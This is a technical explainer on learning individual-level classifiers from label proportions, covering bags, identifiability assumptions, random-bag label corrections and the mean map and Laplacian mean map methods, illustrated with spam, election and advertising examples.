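# Learning Individual-Level Classifiers from Label Proportions and Aggregate Statistics

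## What label proportions are and what a learner must do with them

Learning from label proportions (LLP) is the machine-learning problem of training a classifier for individual cases from groups of unlabeled cases and the share of each class in each group. An ordinary spam filter learns from emails that people have individually marked as spam or legitimate. In the LLP version, the filter must learn to classify individual emails from folders of unmarked emails, each with a single figure such as "75% spam".

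Elections are the classic source of such data. The ballot is secret, but officials publish totals for every district, and a census describes the people who live there. Sun, Sheldon and O'Connor (2017), in *A Probabilistic Approach for Learning with Label Proportions*, treat each region as a group and each person's vote as a hidden label, and take demographic features from individual census records. Fertility clinics have a similar problem. When a clinic transfers several embryos at once, it can count how many implanted, but Hernández-González et al. (2022) point out that current techniques cannot identify which ones, and that earlier studies usually discarded embryos whose individual outcomes were unknown. To keep these embryos, Hernández-González, Inza and colleagues applied LLP to 330 consecutive treatment cycles in *Fitting the data from embryo implantation prediction*.

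Particle physicists lack labels for another reason. A collision produces jets, narrow streams of particles that start from a quark or a gluon, and nobody can look up which one a real jet came from. Theory predicts the share of quark jets in a sample fairly well. In *Weakly Supervised Classification in High Energy Physics*, Dery, Nachman and colleagues (2017) trained a small neural network on simulated collisions, using only those shares. It separated the two kinds of jet as well as a network trained with every label.

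In online advertising, the aggregation is deliberate. Apple and Google have built systems that report purchases to advertisers only as totals, for example per campaign. *Nearly Optimal Sample Complexity for Learning with Label Proportions* (Busa-Fekete, Dick and colleagues, 2025) connects the recent revival of interest in LLP with privacy concerns of this sort. A reviewer of an AI system can similarly have good evidence that 80% of a batch of answers is right but no record of which ones.

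### Instances, bags and risk

An *instance* is one case, here one email. Its *features*, written x, are whatever the learner can observe about it, such as the sender, the words and the number of links. Its *label* y is 1 if the email is spam (a positive) and 0 if it is legitimate (a negative).

A *bag*, such as a folder of emails, is a group of instances for which the learner receives only the total or share of each label. Here k is the number of instances in a bag, m is the number of bags and n is the total number of instances, so n = mk when all bags have the same size. Two folders of four emails give k = 4, m = 2 and n = 8. The *label proportion* α of a bag is the fraction of its instances that are positive, α = (y₁ + … + y_k)/k. If spam is the positive label and three of the four emails in a folder are spam, then α = 0.75. The learner still sees the features of each email.

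The *class prior* p is the share of positives in the whole population. If 30% of a company's email is spam, then p = 0.3. We can estimate p by averaging the bag proportions, weighted by bag size. For example, a folder of four emails with 75% spam and a folder of twelve with 25% spam contain six spam emails out of sixteen, or 37.5%, while a plain average of the two percentages would give 50%.

The symbol η(x) stands for the true probability that an instance with features x is positive. Suppose nine in ten emails with the subject line "Your invoice" and an unknown sender are spam. Then η(x) = 0.9 for these emails, and no classifier that uses only those two features can classify all such emails correctly.

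A classifier h turns the features into a number h(x) between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the instance is positive. A *loss* measures how bad that estimate is once the label comes out. Under the square loss, (y − h(x))², an estimate of 0.8 costs 0.04 if the email turns out to be spam and 0.64 if it does not. The *instance-level risk* is the expected loss on a single instance from the population, in this case on the next email to arrive. For emails with the same features x, an estimate q has expected square loss

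η(x)(1 − q)² + (1 − η(x))q² = (q − η(x))² + η(x)(1 − η(x)).

The second term does not depend on q, so the best possible estimate is q = η(x). For the invoice emails, this estimate still has a loss of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A learner with label proportions therefore has the same target as one with full labels, an h close to η, but has much less label information.

In practice the learner searches a limited class of models. Busa-Fekete and colleagues call the setting *realizable* if that class contains the best possible predictor and *agnostic* otherwise. Suppose each rule in the class marks an email as spam when it contains at least some number of links. The problem is realizable if such a cutoff separates spam from legitimate mail. If the sender matters too, the problem is agnostic, and the learner can only hope to come close to the best rule in the class, which itself makes errors.

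### Sixteen labelings of eight emails

Two folders hold four emails each, with 75% spam in the first and 25% in the second. Without the percentages, there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to label the eight emails. With them, the first folder must have one legitimate email and the second must have one spam email. Each could be any of the four emails in its folder, so 4 × 4 = 16 labelings fit both percentages. The percentages don't favor any of these 16 over the others.

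Larger bags generally leave far more labelings possible. A bag of 64 instances with 32 positives allows about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ labelings, even though the reported proportion rules out about nine tenths of the possibilities. But a proportion of 0% or 100% fixes every label in a bag of any size.

A learner needs something other than the proportions to choose among the labelings, and the features are the obvious candidate. *Rethinking Learning from Label Proportions via Moment Matching* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this by assuming that, given the features of a bag, the labels are independent and each depends only on its own instance. The probability of a labeling is then the product of the individual label probabilities, and the probability of the reported proportion is the sum of these products over all labelings that fit it. Suppose the true spam probabilities in the first folder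 are 0.1, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The labeling in which the first email is the legitimate one has probability 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.454. The three other labelings that fit have probabilities of about 0.022, 0.013 and 0.006. Given that the folder is 75% spam, the first labeling therefore has a probability of about 92%.

That calculation used η, which the learner does not have and must find, at least approximately, from the bags. Restricting the class of models and having several bags both help. Say that the emails in the first folder contain 0, 3, 5 and 6 links and those in the second 0, 1, 2 and 7, and that the learner considers only cutoffs on the number of links, in either direction. The rule "spam if there are at least three links" marks three of the four emails in the first folder, as required. The rule "spam if there are at most five links" also marks three, but not the same three. In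 the second folder, the "at least three" rule marks only the email with seven links, which agrees with the reported 25%, while the "at most five" rule marks the other three emails and fails. Cutoffs of "at least one" and "at least two" links also fit the first folder but fail on the second, where they mark three emails and two emails. Of the sixteen labelings that match the reported proportions, only one can be produced by a cutoff.

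The procedure picks this labeling because of the assumption about links. If the spam emails in the first folder were actually the ones with 0, 3 and 5 links, the procedure would return the same labeling and both percentages would still match, but two emails would have the wrong label.

Dery and colleagues call the task "highly under-constrained" and note that with one bag, a classifier that outputs probabilities can achieve a perfect fit by giving every instance the reported share as its score. In the spam case, all four emails in the first folder would score 0.75, which reproduces the total but doesn't distinguish between the emails. The average square loss on those emails is 0.1875, against 0 for a filter that labels every email correctly. A second bag with a different proportion rules out a single constant score for everything. Dery and colleagues argue that several bags with different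 shares are enough to narrow down the solutions, provided that each class looks the same in every bag.

A learner can also find a good h without recovering the hidden labels of the training bags. Sun and colleagues note that, with enough regions, it may be possible to consistently estimate the parameters of an individual-level voting model, but that this would still not reveal how a particular person voted. If η(x) = 0.6 for some kind of voter, a perfect model outputs 0.6, and any one of those voters could still have voted either way.

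### Two neighboring problems

*Multiple-instance learning* also trains on bags, but each bag has only a yes-or-no label. Under the standard assumption, a bag is positive if at least one member is positive, and negative otherwise. In the spam case both folders are positive, which allows 15 labelings of each folder, or 225 in all, instead of the 16 that the proportions allow. *Learning About Individuals from Group Statistics* (Kück and de Freitas, 2005) makes this comparison using districts where 73%, 25% and 85% of people vote for the same party. Since practically no district votes unanimously, every district is labeled positive, and the labels carry no information about individuals.

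Yes-or-no labels work much better when many bags contain no positives. Kück and de Freitas built such a case from 600 artificial instances in 75 bags of eight, of which 62 were entirely negative and 13 were mixed. Training on yes-or-no labels gave an AUC of 0.885, and training on the fractions gave 0.922. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive above a random negative, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The fractions need not be accurate to help. In a test on 200 annotated photographs, Kück and de Freitas guessed the fraction of each image that showed a given object from the number of words in its caption, and the guesses still improved the classifiers for most objects.

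Multiple-instance learning is still useful when no count is available. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses it to score the individual steps of an AI model's reasoning when the training data record only the outcome of the whole attempt. Cheplygina, Tax and Loog (2014), in *On Classification with Bags, Groups and Sets*, observe that a missed positive often leaves its bag's label unchanged, because another member can keep the bag positive, whereas one false alarm in a negative bag flips the label. A classifier tuned to get bags right can therefore perform poorly on instances. Cheplygina et al. group LLP with the methods that train on bags and predict instances, which they consider impossible without some assumption linking bag labels to instance labels.

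*Quantification* estimates the proportion of positives in a new, unlabeled group, such as the share of complaints among this week's messages, and usually trains on individually labeled instances. LLP instead trains on proportions and has to predict individual labels. A method can estimate proportions accurately and still classify individuals poorly, because individual errors can cancel in a total. For example, if a filter misses ten spam emails and wrongly flags ten legitimate ones, it has made twenty mistakes, but its estimate of the share of spam is still correct.

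### Early work

Kück and de Freitas (2005) presented the problem as a more informative variant of multiple-instance learning. Musicant, Christensen and Olson (2007) came to it from mass spectrometry, a technique for analyzing the chemical makeup of samples, where their data gave output values only in aggregate over several inputs. They examined how to adapt nearest-neighbor methods, neural networks and support vector machines, and they covered numerical outputs as well as classes. Quadrianto, Smola and colleagues gave estimators with convergence guarantees in *Estimating Labels from Label Proportions* (2009, with a shorter version in 2008). One of their motivating examples was a spam folder containing only spam and an inbox with one spam email for every nine legitimate ones. Cheplygina and colleagues later described the three lines of work as having independently named closely related ideas.

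### Random and structured bags

What a learner can get from bags depends heavily on how they were formed. *Random bags* contain instances drawn independently from one population. Busa-Fekete and colleagues study this case, which is like shuffling n emails and splitting them into m folders of k. The bags' proportions vary around the class prior p, and vary less when the bags are larger. With p = 0.5 and k = 64, about three bags in four contain between 28 and 36 positives, so most bags have similar proportions.

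*Structured bags* have members that share something, such as a region or a patient. When the members share a feature value, the bags are called *feature bags*, as with one folder per sender's domain. *LLP-Bench* (Brahmbhatt, Pokala and colleagues, 2023) notes that experiments on images have mostly used random bags, while real tabular data, especially in advertising, tends to come in feature bags because the platform computes totals by category.

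The difference between random and structured bags matters because many methods with theoretical guarantees assume random bags. Ma and colleagues object that voters in one region resemble each other and that advertising platforms group users by fixed attributes. In their experiments, methods designed for random bags underperformed on other kinds of bags. With structured bags, the learner must also assume that something stays constant across bags, such as what spam looks like or the probability that an email with given features is spam.

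## When group proportions determine individual labels

With unlimited bags, every average a learner computes converges to its true value. The proportions *determine* η(x) if only one function η then fits everything the learner observes. If two different functions fit, more data of the same kind cannot distinguish them.

Whether group proportions determine individual labels depends on what stays constant from bag to bag. The *stable class-conditionals* assumption is that each class has the same feature distribution in every bag (p(x|y, bag) = p(x|y)). This is natural for spam, since one folder may hold more spam than another, but the spam itself looks the same. The *stable label rule* assumption is that the label probability depends only on the features, not on the bag (p(y|x, bag) = p(y|x)). This is natural for elections if people of the same age, income and education vote alike wherever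 they live.

### Separating the classes

Let p₊(x) be the distribution of features among positives and p₋(x) the distribution among negatives. Under stable class-conditionals, every bag is a mixture of these two distributions, and only the mixing share changes. In a large bag with proportion α, the features have the distribution

q(x) = α p₊(x) + (1 − α) p₋(x).

The learner knows α and can estimate q from the unlabeled members. Two bags with different proportions therefore give two equations in two unknowns, and the solution is

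p₊(x) = [(1 − α₂) q₁(x) − (1 − α₁) q₂(x)] / (α₁ − α₂),

p₋(x) = [α₁ q₂(x) − α₂ q₁(x)] / (α₁ − α₂).

Take two large folders, one with 75% spam and one with 25%. The phrase "your invoice" appears in 32% of the emails in the first folder and 16% in the second. The formulas give a rate of 40% among spam and 8% among legitimate emails. As a check, 0.75 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.08 = 0.32. The learner can repeat this for every value of x, and Bayes' rule then turns the two class distributions into η:

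η(x) = p p₊(x) / [p p₊(x) + (1 − p) p₋(x)].

The probability that an email with the phrase is spam depends on the class prior p. It is 0.68 when 30% of emails in the population are spam and 0.83 when 50% are.

The learner doesn't need a pure sample of each class. Quadrianto and colleagues describe a store that wants to send coupons only to people who would not buy without one. People who bought when there was no discount are all regular buyers, and their features have distribution q₁. People who bought during a discount are a mixture of regular and coupon-only buyers, with feature distribution q₂, and the store can estimate the share of each group with a randomized trial. If regular buyers make up 60% of the mixture, the features of coupon-only buyers have the distribution (q₂ − 0.6 q₁)/0.4. The calculation fails if the distribution of regular buyers' features changes during a discount.

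With more than two classes, the proportions form a matrix with one row per bag and one column per class. The mixture equations have a single solution if this matrix has full column rank, meaning that no column is a weighted sum of the others. This requires at least as many bags as classes, but that is not always enough. Suppose three folders contain spam, newsletters and personal mail in the shares 50/30/20, 30/50/20 and 40/40/20. Personal mail makes up 20% of every folder, so its column is a quarter of the sum of the other two. If the rate of some phrase rose by one percentage point in both spam and newsletters and fell by four points in personal mail, its overall rate in each folder would stay the same. The learner can therefore work out how the phrase's rate differs between spam and newsletters, but not its rate in personal mail.

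With two classes, the rank condition only requires two bags with different proportions. The size of the difference matters, though, because the formulas divide by α₁ − α₂. Proportions of 75% and 25% double any difference in the measured rates, whereas 52% and 48% multiply it by 25. Scott and Zhang (2020), in *Learning from Label Proportions*, therefore pair bags with unequal proportions and weight each pair more heavily as the square of the gap grows. Their target is the balanced error, the average of the error rates on positives and negatives, which does not depend on p. They prove that the method approaches the lowest possible balanced error whatever p₊ and p₋ are, provided the underlying proportions vary across bags.

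Small bags complicate this, because the reported proportion can differ from the underlying one. Scott and Zhang give the example of two bags of eight with underlying proportions of 0.45 and 0.55, whose reported proportions are in the wrong order 26% of the time. They address this by merging many small bags into large ones before comparing them. Quadrianto and colleagues apply the mixture equations to average features instead of whole distributions, which gives an estimator called the mean map.

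### Recovering the label rule from different mixes

Under the stable label rule, each member contributes its own label probability to the bag's total, so the expected proportion is an average of η:

E[α | x₁, …, x_k] = (η(x₁) + … + η(x_k)) / k.

Suppose instances come in two types, a and b. In bags with three a's for every b, the average reported proportion is 0.6. In bags with one a for every three b's, it is 0.4. Then

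(3η(a) + η(b))/4 = 0.6 and (η(a) + 3η(b))/4 = 0.4,

so η(a) = 0.7 and η(b) = 0.3. The learner needs many bags of each mix, since a single bag of four can only report 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. In the study of elections, fitting this equation across districts is known as Goodman's regression.

If every bag has equal numbers of a and b, both equations become (η(a) + η(b))/2 = 0.5. Any two probabilities that sum to 1 then fit equally well, including 0.7 and 0.3, 0.5 and 0.5, or 0 and 1. In general, to determine the probabilities uniquely, the matrix of each type's share in each bag, with one row per bag and one column per type, must have full column rank. The mix of features therefore has to vary across bags, whereas under stable class-conditionals the mix of labels has to vary.

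Ten yes-or-no features define 1,024 types, so the learner would need bags with at least 1,024 different mixes to estimate η separately for each type. Restricting the class of models reduces this number. If η is a weighted sum of the ten features plus a constant, there are eleven unknowns, and eleven bags can be enough if their average features don't all satisfy the same linear equation.

In *On Learning from Label Proportions*, Yu, Choromanski and colleagues (2014) found that differences between groups had a large effect on accuracy in a test on US census data. They trained a linear classifier to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, using only the proportion in each group who did. Grouping people by relationship status gave five groups and an error rate of 18.6%. Grouping them by race also gave five groups, but the error rate was 24.0%, barely below the 24.3% from assigning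 each person the majority label of their group. Yu and colleagues explain that the racial groups had very similar distributions of features, so most of them were redundant.

If labels are independent given the features, the spread of the reported proportions also depends on η. Consider bags with exactly one a and one b. With η(a) = 0.7 and η(b) = 0.3, both members are positive in 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% of bags. If both probabilities were 0.5, this would happen in 25% of bags, though the average proportion is 0.5 in either case. The learner can therefore find the sum and the product of the two probabilities and conclude that they are 0.7 and 0.3. It cannot tell which belongs to a, because swapping them leaves the distribution of reported proportions unchanged. Ma and colleagues train classifiers on statistics of this kind. They prove that matching only the average proportion determines only each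 bag's average of η, and that adding higher-order statistics can shrink the set of classifiers that fit but never enlarge it.

### Why the two assumptions conflict

It would be convenient to assume both kinds of stability, but if the classes overlap and the bags have different underlying proportions, at most one can hold. Under stable class-conditionals, Bayes' rule gives the label probability inside a bag whose underlying proportion is α:

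p(y = 1 | x, bag) = α p₊(x) / [α p₊(x) + (1 − α) p₋(x)].

When x is equally likely under both classes, p₊(x) = p₋(x) and the right-hand side equals α. The same email then has a spam probability of 0.8 in a folder with prior 0.8 and 0.3 in a folder with prior 0.3. The label rule changes with the prior in this way at every x that both classes can produce. If the features identify the class with certainty, the rule stays the same because the probability is 0 or 1 in every bag.

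The conflict also occurs in reverse. In the example with types a and b, the label rule is the same in all bags, but the positives differ between bags. Type a makes up 87.5% of the positives in bags with three a's for every b, and 43.75% in bags with three b's for every a.

Franco, Comarela and Crovella (2023), in *Evaluating LLP Methods*, name four variants of the problem according to which assumptions hold.

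| Variant | Stable class-conditionals | Stable label rule | What can reveal η |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | yes | yes | chance differences between random bags |
| Simple | yes | no | different label proportions |
| Intermediate | no | yes | different mixes of features |
| Hard | no | no | neither assumption is available |

Franco and colleagues use statistical tests to identify the variant of a dataset. One checks whether knowing the bag improves predictions of the label once the features are known. These tests require individual labels, so they work for benchmark data but not for a learner that has only proportions.

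The proportions allow a partial check of these assumptions using a single yes-or-no feature. Under stable class-conditionals, the share of instances with the feature cannot differ between two bags by more than the label proportions do, because the difference is (α₁ − α₂) times the difference between the feature's probabilities in the two classes. Under a stable label rule, the same argument shows that the label proportions cannot differ by more than the feature shares. In the bags of a's and b's, the share of a's differs by 50 points and the expected proportion by 20, which rules out stable class-conditionals. In the two folders, the spam share differs by 50 points and the use of the invoice phrase by 16, which rules out a stable label rule based on that phrase alone. A rule that uses more features could still be stable. Passing the check proves little, since data of the hard variant can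 pass it too.

### Random bags

Random bags satisfy both assumptions. They all have the same expected proportion, p, but the chance differences in their actual proportions are enough to determine η.

Take one instance with features x in a random bag of size k. The total number of positives in the bag is kα. This instance contributes η(x) to the expected total. Each of the other k − 1 instances is an independent draw from the population, so it contributes p, whatever x is. Hence

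E[kα | x] = η(x) + (k − 1)p,

and subtracting the contribution of the others gives

E[kα − (k − 1)p | x] = η(x).

The learner can estimate p from the bags and then assign each instance the corrected label kα − (k − 1)p. The average corrected label of all instances with features x approaches η(x).

For example, let k = 4 and p = 0.3, and let invoice emails from unknown senders be spam with probability 0.9. The other three emails in a bag contain 0.9 spam emails on average, so a bag containing a randomly chosen invoice email has 1.8 on average, or 45%, compared with 30% across all bags. Subtracting the other three emails' 0.9 from 1.8 recovers the invoice email's spam probability of 0.9. Only averages of the corrected labels are meaningful, because individual labels can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. A bag without spam gives each of its members −0.9, and a bag with four spam emails gives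 each 3.1.

Busa-Fekete, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Easy Learning from Label Proportions*, derive this correction differently. They give each instance a random label that is positive with probability α, which is equivalent to copying the label of a randomly chosen member of the bag. With probability 1/k, the copied label is the instance's own, and otherwise it comes from an unrelated member. The average random label is therefore η(x)/k + (k − 1)p/k, and solving for η(x) gives the same formula. For several classes, they use kα_c − (k − 1)p_c for each class c, where α_c is the share of the class in the bag and p_c is its share in the population.

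Sometimes the label is a count, such as the number of purchases after a click on an advertisement. Applebaum, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Learning from Label Proportions with General Loss Functions*, distinguish reports that list how many clicks led to zero, one or two purchases from reports that give only the total number of purchases. With only the total, the same subtraction gives the expected number of purchases for a click with features x, but it does not by itself give the probability of each number.

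As bags grow, the effect of a single instance on the total becomes harder to detect. With k = 64, bags that contain an invoice email average 30.9% spam instead of 30%, while a bag's proportion varies by about 6 points by chance. The identity still holds, but the learner needs many more bags to use it. Scott and Zhang make a related point about experiments with random bags, and describe the limiting case, where all proportions are the same, as intractable.

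Random bags also fit the mixture equations if we sort them by their reported proportions. In random bags of four with one reported positive, each member is positive with probability 1/4, and its features follow p₊ if it is positive and p₋ if it is not. The members' features therefore follow a mixture with α = 0.25. In bags with three reported positives, they follow a mixture with α = 0.75, so the learner can solve for p₊ and p₋ as before.

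The identity depends on the other members of the bag being unrelated to x. Suppose each bag of four contains only a's or only b's, with equally many bags of each kind, and η(a) = 0.7, η(b) = 0.3 and p = 0.5. The average corrected label is then 4 × 0.7 − 3 × 0.5 = 1.3 for a and 4 × 0.3 − 3 × 0.5 = −0.3 for b, neither of which can be a probability. For these bags, the uncorrected average proportion gives the correct values of 0.7 for a and 0.3 for b.

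### Proportions of one half and nearly pure bags

If every bag is exactly 50% positive, a classifier that labels half of each bag positive matches the proportions, and so does the classifier that makes the opposite predictions. Yu and colleagues point out that a classifier can therefore match every bag perfectly and be wrong about every instance. The mixture equations have the same symmetry, because exchanging the two classes leaves (p₊ + p₋)/2 unchanged.

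If 30% of the instances in every bag were positive, the proportions would rule out the complement of a correct classifier, which would label 70% positive. Many other incorrect classifiers would remain, because any classifier that labels 30% of each bag positive matches the proportions.

An expected proportion of one half causes trouble only when the reported proportion never varies. In random bags of four with p = 0.5, a classifier that gets every label wrong matches the total only when the bag contains two positives, which is the case for 37.5% of bags. Yu and colleagues use a classifier's error rate to derive how often it matches the proportions of random bags, assuming it labels the right share of instances positive overall. Their formula implies that a classifier with 20% errors matches the exact proportion in about 49% of bags of four, while a perfect classifier matches it in all of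 them.

At the other extreme, nearly all instances in a bag have the same label. For such bags, Yu and colleagues give a guarantee that requires no assumption about how the bags formed. If a folder of 100 emails contains 95 spam emails and a classifier marks exactly 95 emails as spam, it can wrongly flag at most five, because only five are legitimate. Since its total is correct, it misses as many spam emails as it wrongly flags legitimate ones, so it makes at most ten errors.

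In general, if the rarer label makes up at most a fraction u of a bag, and the predicted proportion is within ε of the reported one, the classifier is right on at least a fraction 1 − 2u − ε of the instances. This bound is tight, because a classifier can match the reported proportion while flagging all five legitimate emails and missing five spam emails. For u = 0.5, the bound guarantees nothing, consistent with the complement example.

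### Correlated labels within a bag

Members of a household may influence each other's votes, and cells from one patient share that patient's illness. The two basic equations can hold despite such correlations. Scott and Zhang allow the labels in a bag to depend on each other in any way, and in a different way in each bag, as long as an instance with a given label still has the feature distribution of its class. Their method remains consistent as the number of bags grows, but the guarantee no longer improves with the number of instances in each bag. The equation for the stable label rule also holds, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values even when the terms are correlated. It requires that each instance's label probability, given the features of the whole bag, depend only on that instance's own features.

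Methods that use the spread of the proportions are more vulnerable to correlation between labels. In the bags with one a and one b, where η(a) = 0.7 and η(b) = 0.3, independent labels are both positive in 21% of bags. Suppose instead that the labels are slightly correlated, so that both are positive in 25% of bags, both are negative in 25% and exactly one is positive in 50%. Two independent fair coin flips give the same distribution of totals, so a learner that assumes independence would conclude that η(a) = η(b) = 0.5.

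Ma and colleagues assume independence given the features. Even under this assumption, they prove only that the best-fitting classifier has the same bag statistics as the ideal one, not that it converges to the ideal one. They leave open whether the method is consistent for real structured bags such as blood samples, where unobserved physiological factors may make cells from the same donor correlated.

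A hidden factor that varies with the features is worse, because it also breaks the stable label rule. Suppose half the districts have three a's for every b, and the other half have one a for every three b's. Every voter supports a party with probability 0.6 in the first half and 0.4 in the second, regardless of type. The district totals are the same as in the earlier example, so the learner again estimates η(a) = 0.7 and η(b) = 0.3, but the true rates across the whole population are 0.55 and 0.45.

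## Recovering class averages from bag averages: the mean map and its Laplacian version

The mean map uses the bags to estimate the average features of each class, then fits a linear classifier to those averages without guessing the label of any instance. This works because, in logistic regression and several similar methods, the training objective depends on the labels only through one average.

### The mean operator

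The label y is 1 for a positive instance and −1 for a negative one. A linear classifier gives each instance a score θ·x, a weighted sum of its features x, and predicts positive if the score is above zero. Logistic regression chooses the weights θ that minimize the average of log(1 + e^(−yθ·x)), a loss that is smaller when the score and the label have the same sign.

For any score s, log(1 + e^(−s)) − log(1 + e^s) = −s. The loss therefore splits into a part that ignores the label and a part that is linear in it:

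log(1 + e^(−ys)) = ½[log(1 + e^(−s)) + log(1 + e^s)] − ½ys.

An instance with a score of 2 has a loss of 0.127 if it is positive and 2.127 if it is negative. The average of the two is 1.127, and the label moves the loss down or up by 1. Averaging over all n instances gives

average loss = (1/2n) Σ [log(1 + e^(−θ·x)) + log(1 + e^(θ·x))] − ½ θ·μ, with μ = (1/n) Σ yx.

The learner can compute the first term from the unlabeled features. The labels appear only in μ, the *mean operator*, which has one entry per feature.

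Quadrianto and colleagues built their method on this property of logistic regression and related models. Patrini, Nock and colleagues (2014), in *(Almost) No Label No Cry*, proved that the same split works for all symmetric proper losses, which also include the square loss. A loss is proper if the true label probability minimizes its expected value, and symmetric if errors on positives and negatives cost the same. Patrini and colleagues call μ a sufficient statistic for the labels, because two labelings with the same μ have the same loss, up to a constant, for every θ. For example, if four instances have feature values 1, 2, 3 and 4, then Σ yx = 0 whether the positives are 1 and 4 or 2 and 3. Logistic regression fits the same classifier to both labelings, although they disagree on every instance.

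The hinge loss, which support vector machines use, does not split this way. *Loss factorization, weakly supervised learning and label noise robustness* (Patrini, Nielsen and colleagues, 2016) shows that every loss of this general type has a label-free part and a label part, but that outside a certain class the label part depends on the model, so the learner would need a different average for every θ it considers. The paper also shows that μ equals the covariance between features and labels plus (2p − 1) times the average of the features. The learner can compute the second term without labels, so only the covariance is missing.

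### From bag averages to a classifier

Under stable class-conditionals, each class has the same average features in every bag. Quadrianto and colleagues then proceed in four steps:

1. Compute the average features x̄ⱼ of each bag j.
2. Find the class averages μ₊ and μ₋ for which αⱼμ₊ + (1 − αⱼ)μ₋ is as close as possible to x̄ⱼ across the bags. If A is the matrix of proportions, with one row per bag and one column per class, and X̄ stacks the bag averages, the least-squares solution is (AᵀA)⁻¹AᵀX̄.
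3. Combine the class averages into an estimate of the mean operator, μ̂ = pμ₊ − (1 − p)μ₋.
4. Minimize the label-free term minus ½θ·μ̂, plus a penalty λ‖θ‖² that keeps the weights small. This problem is convex, so a standard solver finds the best θ.

Suppose two bags of equal size have proportions 0.8 and 0.3, and a feature averages 1.4 in the first and −0.1 in the second. The equations are

0.8μ₊ + 0.2μ₋ = 1.4 and 0.3μ₊ + 0.7μ₋ = −0.1,

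so μ₊ = 2 and μ₋ = −1. With p = 0.55, the mean operator is 0.55 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 = 1.55.

The calculation is even simpler if one bag contains only positives and the other is the group we want to classify. For a spam folder and an inbox with a spam share of ρ, the estimate is 2ρ times the spam folder's average minus the inbox's average. The legitimate emails in the inbox contribute exactly what they would with full labels, so the only error comes from the difference between the average spam email in the folder and in the inbox.

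Quadrianto and colleagues compared the mean map with the sampling method of Kück and de Freitas, which repeatedly guesses the hidden labels. On US census data about income, the error rates were 18.9% and 18.7% respectively, against 24.6% for always predicting the larger class. The mean map took less than two minutes to train on each dataset, while sampling took 15 minutes on average.

### Noise when the proportions are close

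The solution of the two equations is a weighted difference of the bag averages:

μ₊ = 1.4x̄₁ − 0.4x̄₂ and μ₋ = 1.6x̄₂ − 0.6x̄₁.

If the bag averages have independent random errors of the same typical size, the error in μ₊ is typically √(1.4² + 0.4²) ≈ 1.5 times that size, and the error in μ₋ about 1.7 times. With proportions of 0.52 and 0.48, the first formula becomes μ₊ = 13x̄₁ − 12x̄₂, and the factor is about 18 for both classes. A typical error of 0.1 in each bag average then becomes an error of about 1.8 in each class average, when the true class averages are only 3 apart. Random errors shrink with the square root of the bag size, so the second pair of bags needs about 150 times as many instances as the first to estimate μ₊ equally precisely.

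Errors in the reported proportions also matter more when the bags have similar proportions. If someone reports 0.52 and 0.48 as 0.53 and 0.47, the estimated distance between the classes falls from 3 to 2. Reporting 0.8 and 0.3 as 0.81 and 0.29 only reduces it to 2.9.

Quadrianto and colleagues prove that the error in μ̂ shrinks in proportion to 1/√k as the bags grow, the same rate as with full labels. But the constant in their bound depends on the inverse of the proportion matrix, which produces the factor of 18. They also show that if μ̂ is off by a distance ε, the weights change by at most ε/λ, and the regularized training loss on the true labels is at most ε²/λ above its minimum.

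In their experiments with three classes, the error rate depended on the class proportions in the bags. On a DNA dataset, it was 14.8% when two of the three bags were pure and 31.3% when every bag contained all three classes. Always predicting the largest class gave an error rate of 41.6%. Having more bags than classes also helps if the learner weights the bags by their size and by how well they separate the classes. With eight bags of gene sequences, optimized weights reduced the error rate from 33.4% to 21.1%.

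### When class averages differ between bags

The mean map can fail badly if its assumption is wrong. *∝SVM for learning with label proportions* (2013) argues that the assumption fails in many applications, such as voting, where the features of a party's supporters can depend heavily on the region. Patrini's *Learning from Aggregates* gives the example of unemployment, where the mean map assumes that unemployed people behave the same way online, on average, in every county.

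Suppose the two bags above come from one region, and a second region has class averages of 12 for positives and 9 for negatives. The second region's two bags have positive proportions of 0.4 and 0.1, so their averages are 10.2 and 9.3. Positives are 3 units above negatives in both regions. The mean map fits a single pair of class averages to all four bags and estimates 0.1 for positives and 8.6 for negatives. It places positives below negatives because the region with higher feature values has fewer positives.

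Without the assumption, each bag has its own class averages bⱼ⁺ and bⱼ⁻, but still only one equation per feature:

x̄ⱼ = αⱼbⱼ⁺ + (1 − αⱼ)bⱼ⁻.

With m bags there are 2m unknowns and m equations. In the bag with proportion 0.8 and average 1.4, class averages of 2 and −1 fit, and so do 1.5 and 1. To choose among the solutions, Patrini and colleagues assume that similar bags have similar class averages. Their *Laplacian mean map* minimizes

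Σⱼ wⱼ‖x̄ⱼ − αⱼbⱼ⁺ − (1 − αⱼ)bⱼ⁻‖² + γ Σⱼ,ₗ vⱼₗ(‖bⱼ⁺ − bₗ⁺‖² + ‖bⱼ⁻ − bₗ⁻‖²).

Here wⱼ is the weight of bag j, γ sets the strength of the penalty, and vⱼₗ is the similarity of bags j and l. One choice for vⱼₗ in the paper decays exponentially with the distance between the bags' average features. In the example with two regions, bags from different regions are far apart, so vⱼₗ can be close to zero for them. The penalty then links only bags from the same region, and the method recovers 2 and −1 for the first region and 12 and 9 for the second.

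The minimum has a closed form. Let B stack the 2m unknown averages, let P be the m × 2m matrix with αⱼ and 1 − αⱼ in row j, and let W be the diagonal matrix of the weights. The penalty can be written as γ times a quadratic form in B with a matrix L, the Laplacian of the similarities, which gives the method its name. Then

B = (PᵀWP + γL)⁻¹PᵀWX̄.

The matrix to invert has 2m rows, so the computation for this step depends on the number of bags, not the number of instances. The learner computes αⱼbⱼ⁺ − (1 − αⱼ)bⱼ⁻ for each bag, averages these vectors weighted by bag size to get μ̂, and fits θ as before.

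With only two bags, the Laplacian version gives the same answer as the mean map, because a single pair of class averages fits both bags' equations exactly and has a penalty of zero. In Patrini and colleagues' experiments on a credit-approval dataset, both methods had an AUC of 0.811 with two bags. With 32 bags, the mean map had an AUC of 0.895 and the Laplacian version 0.908.

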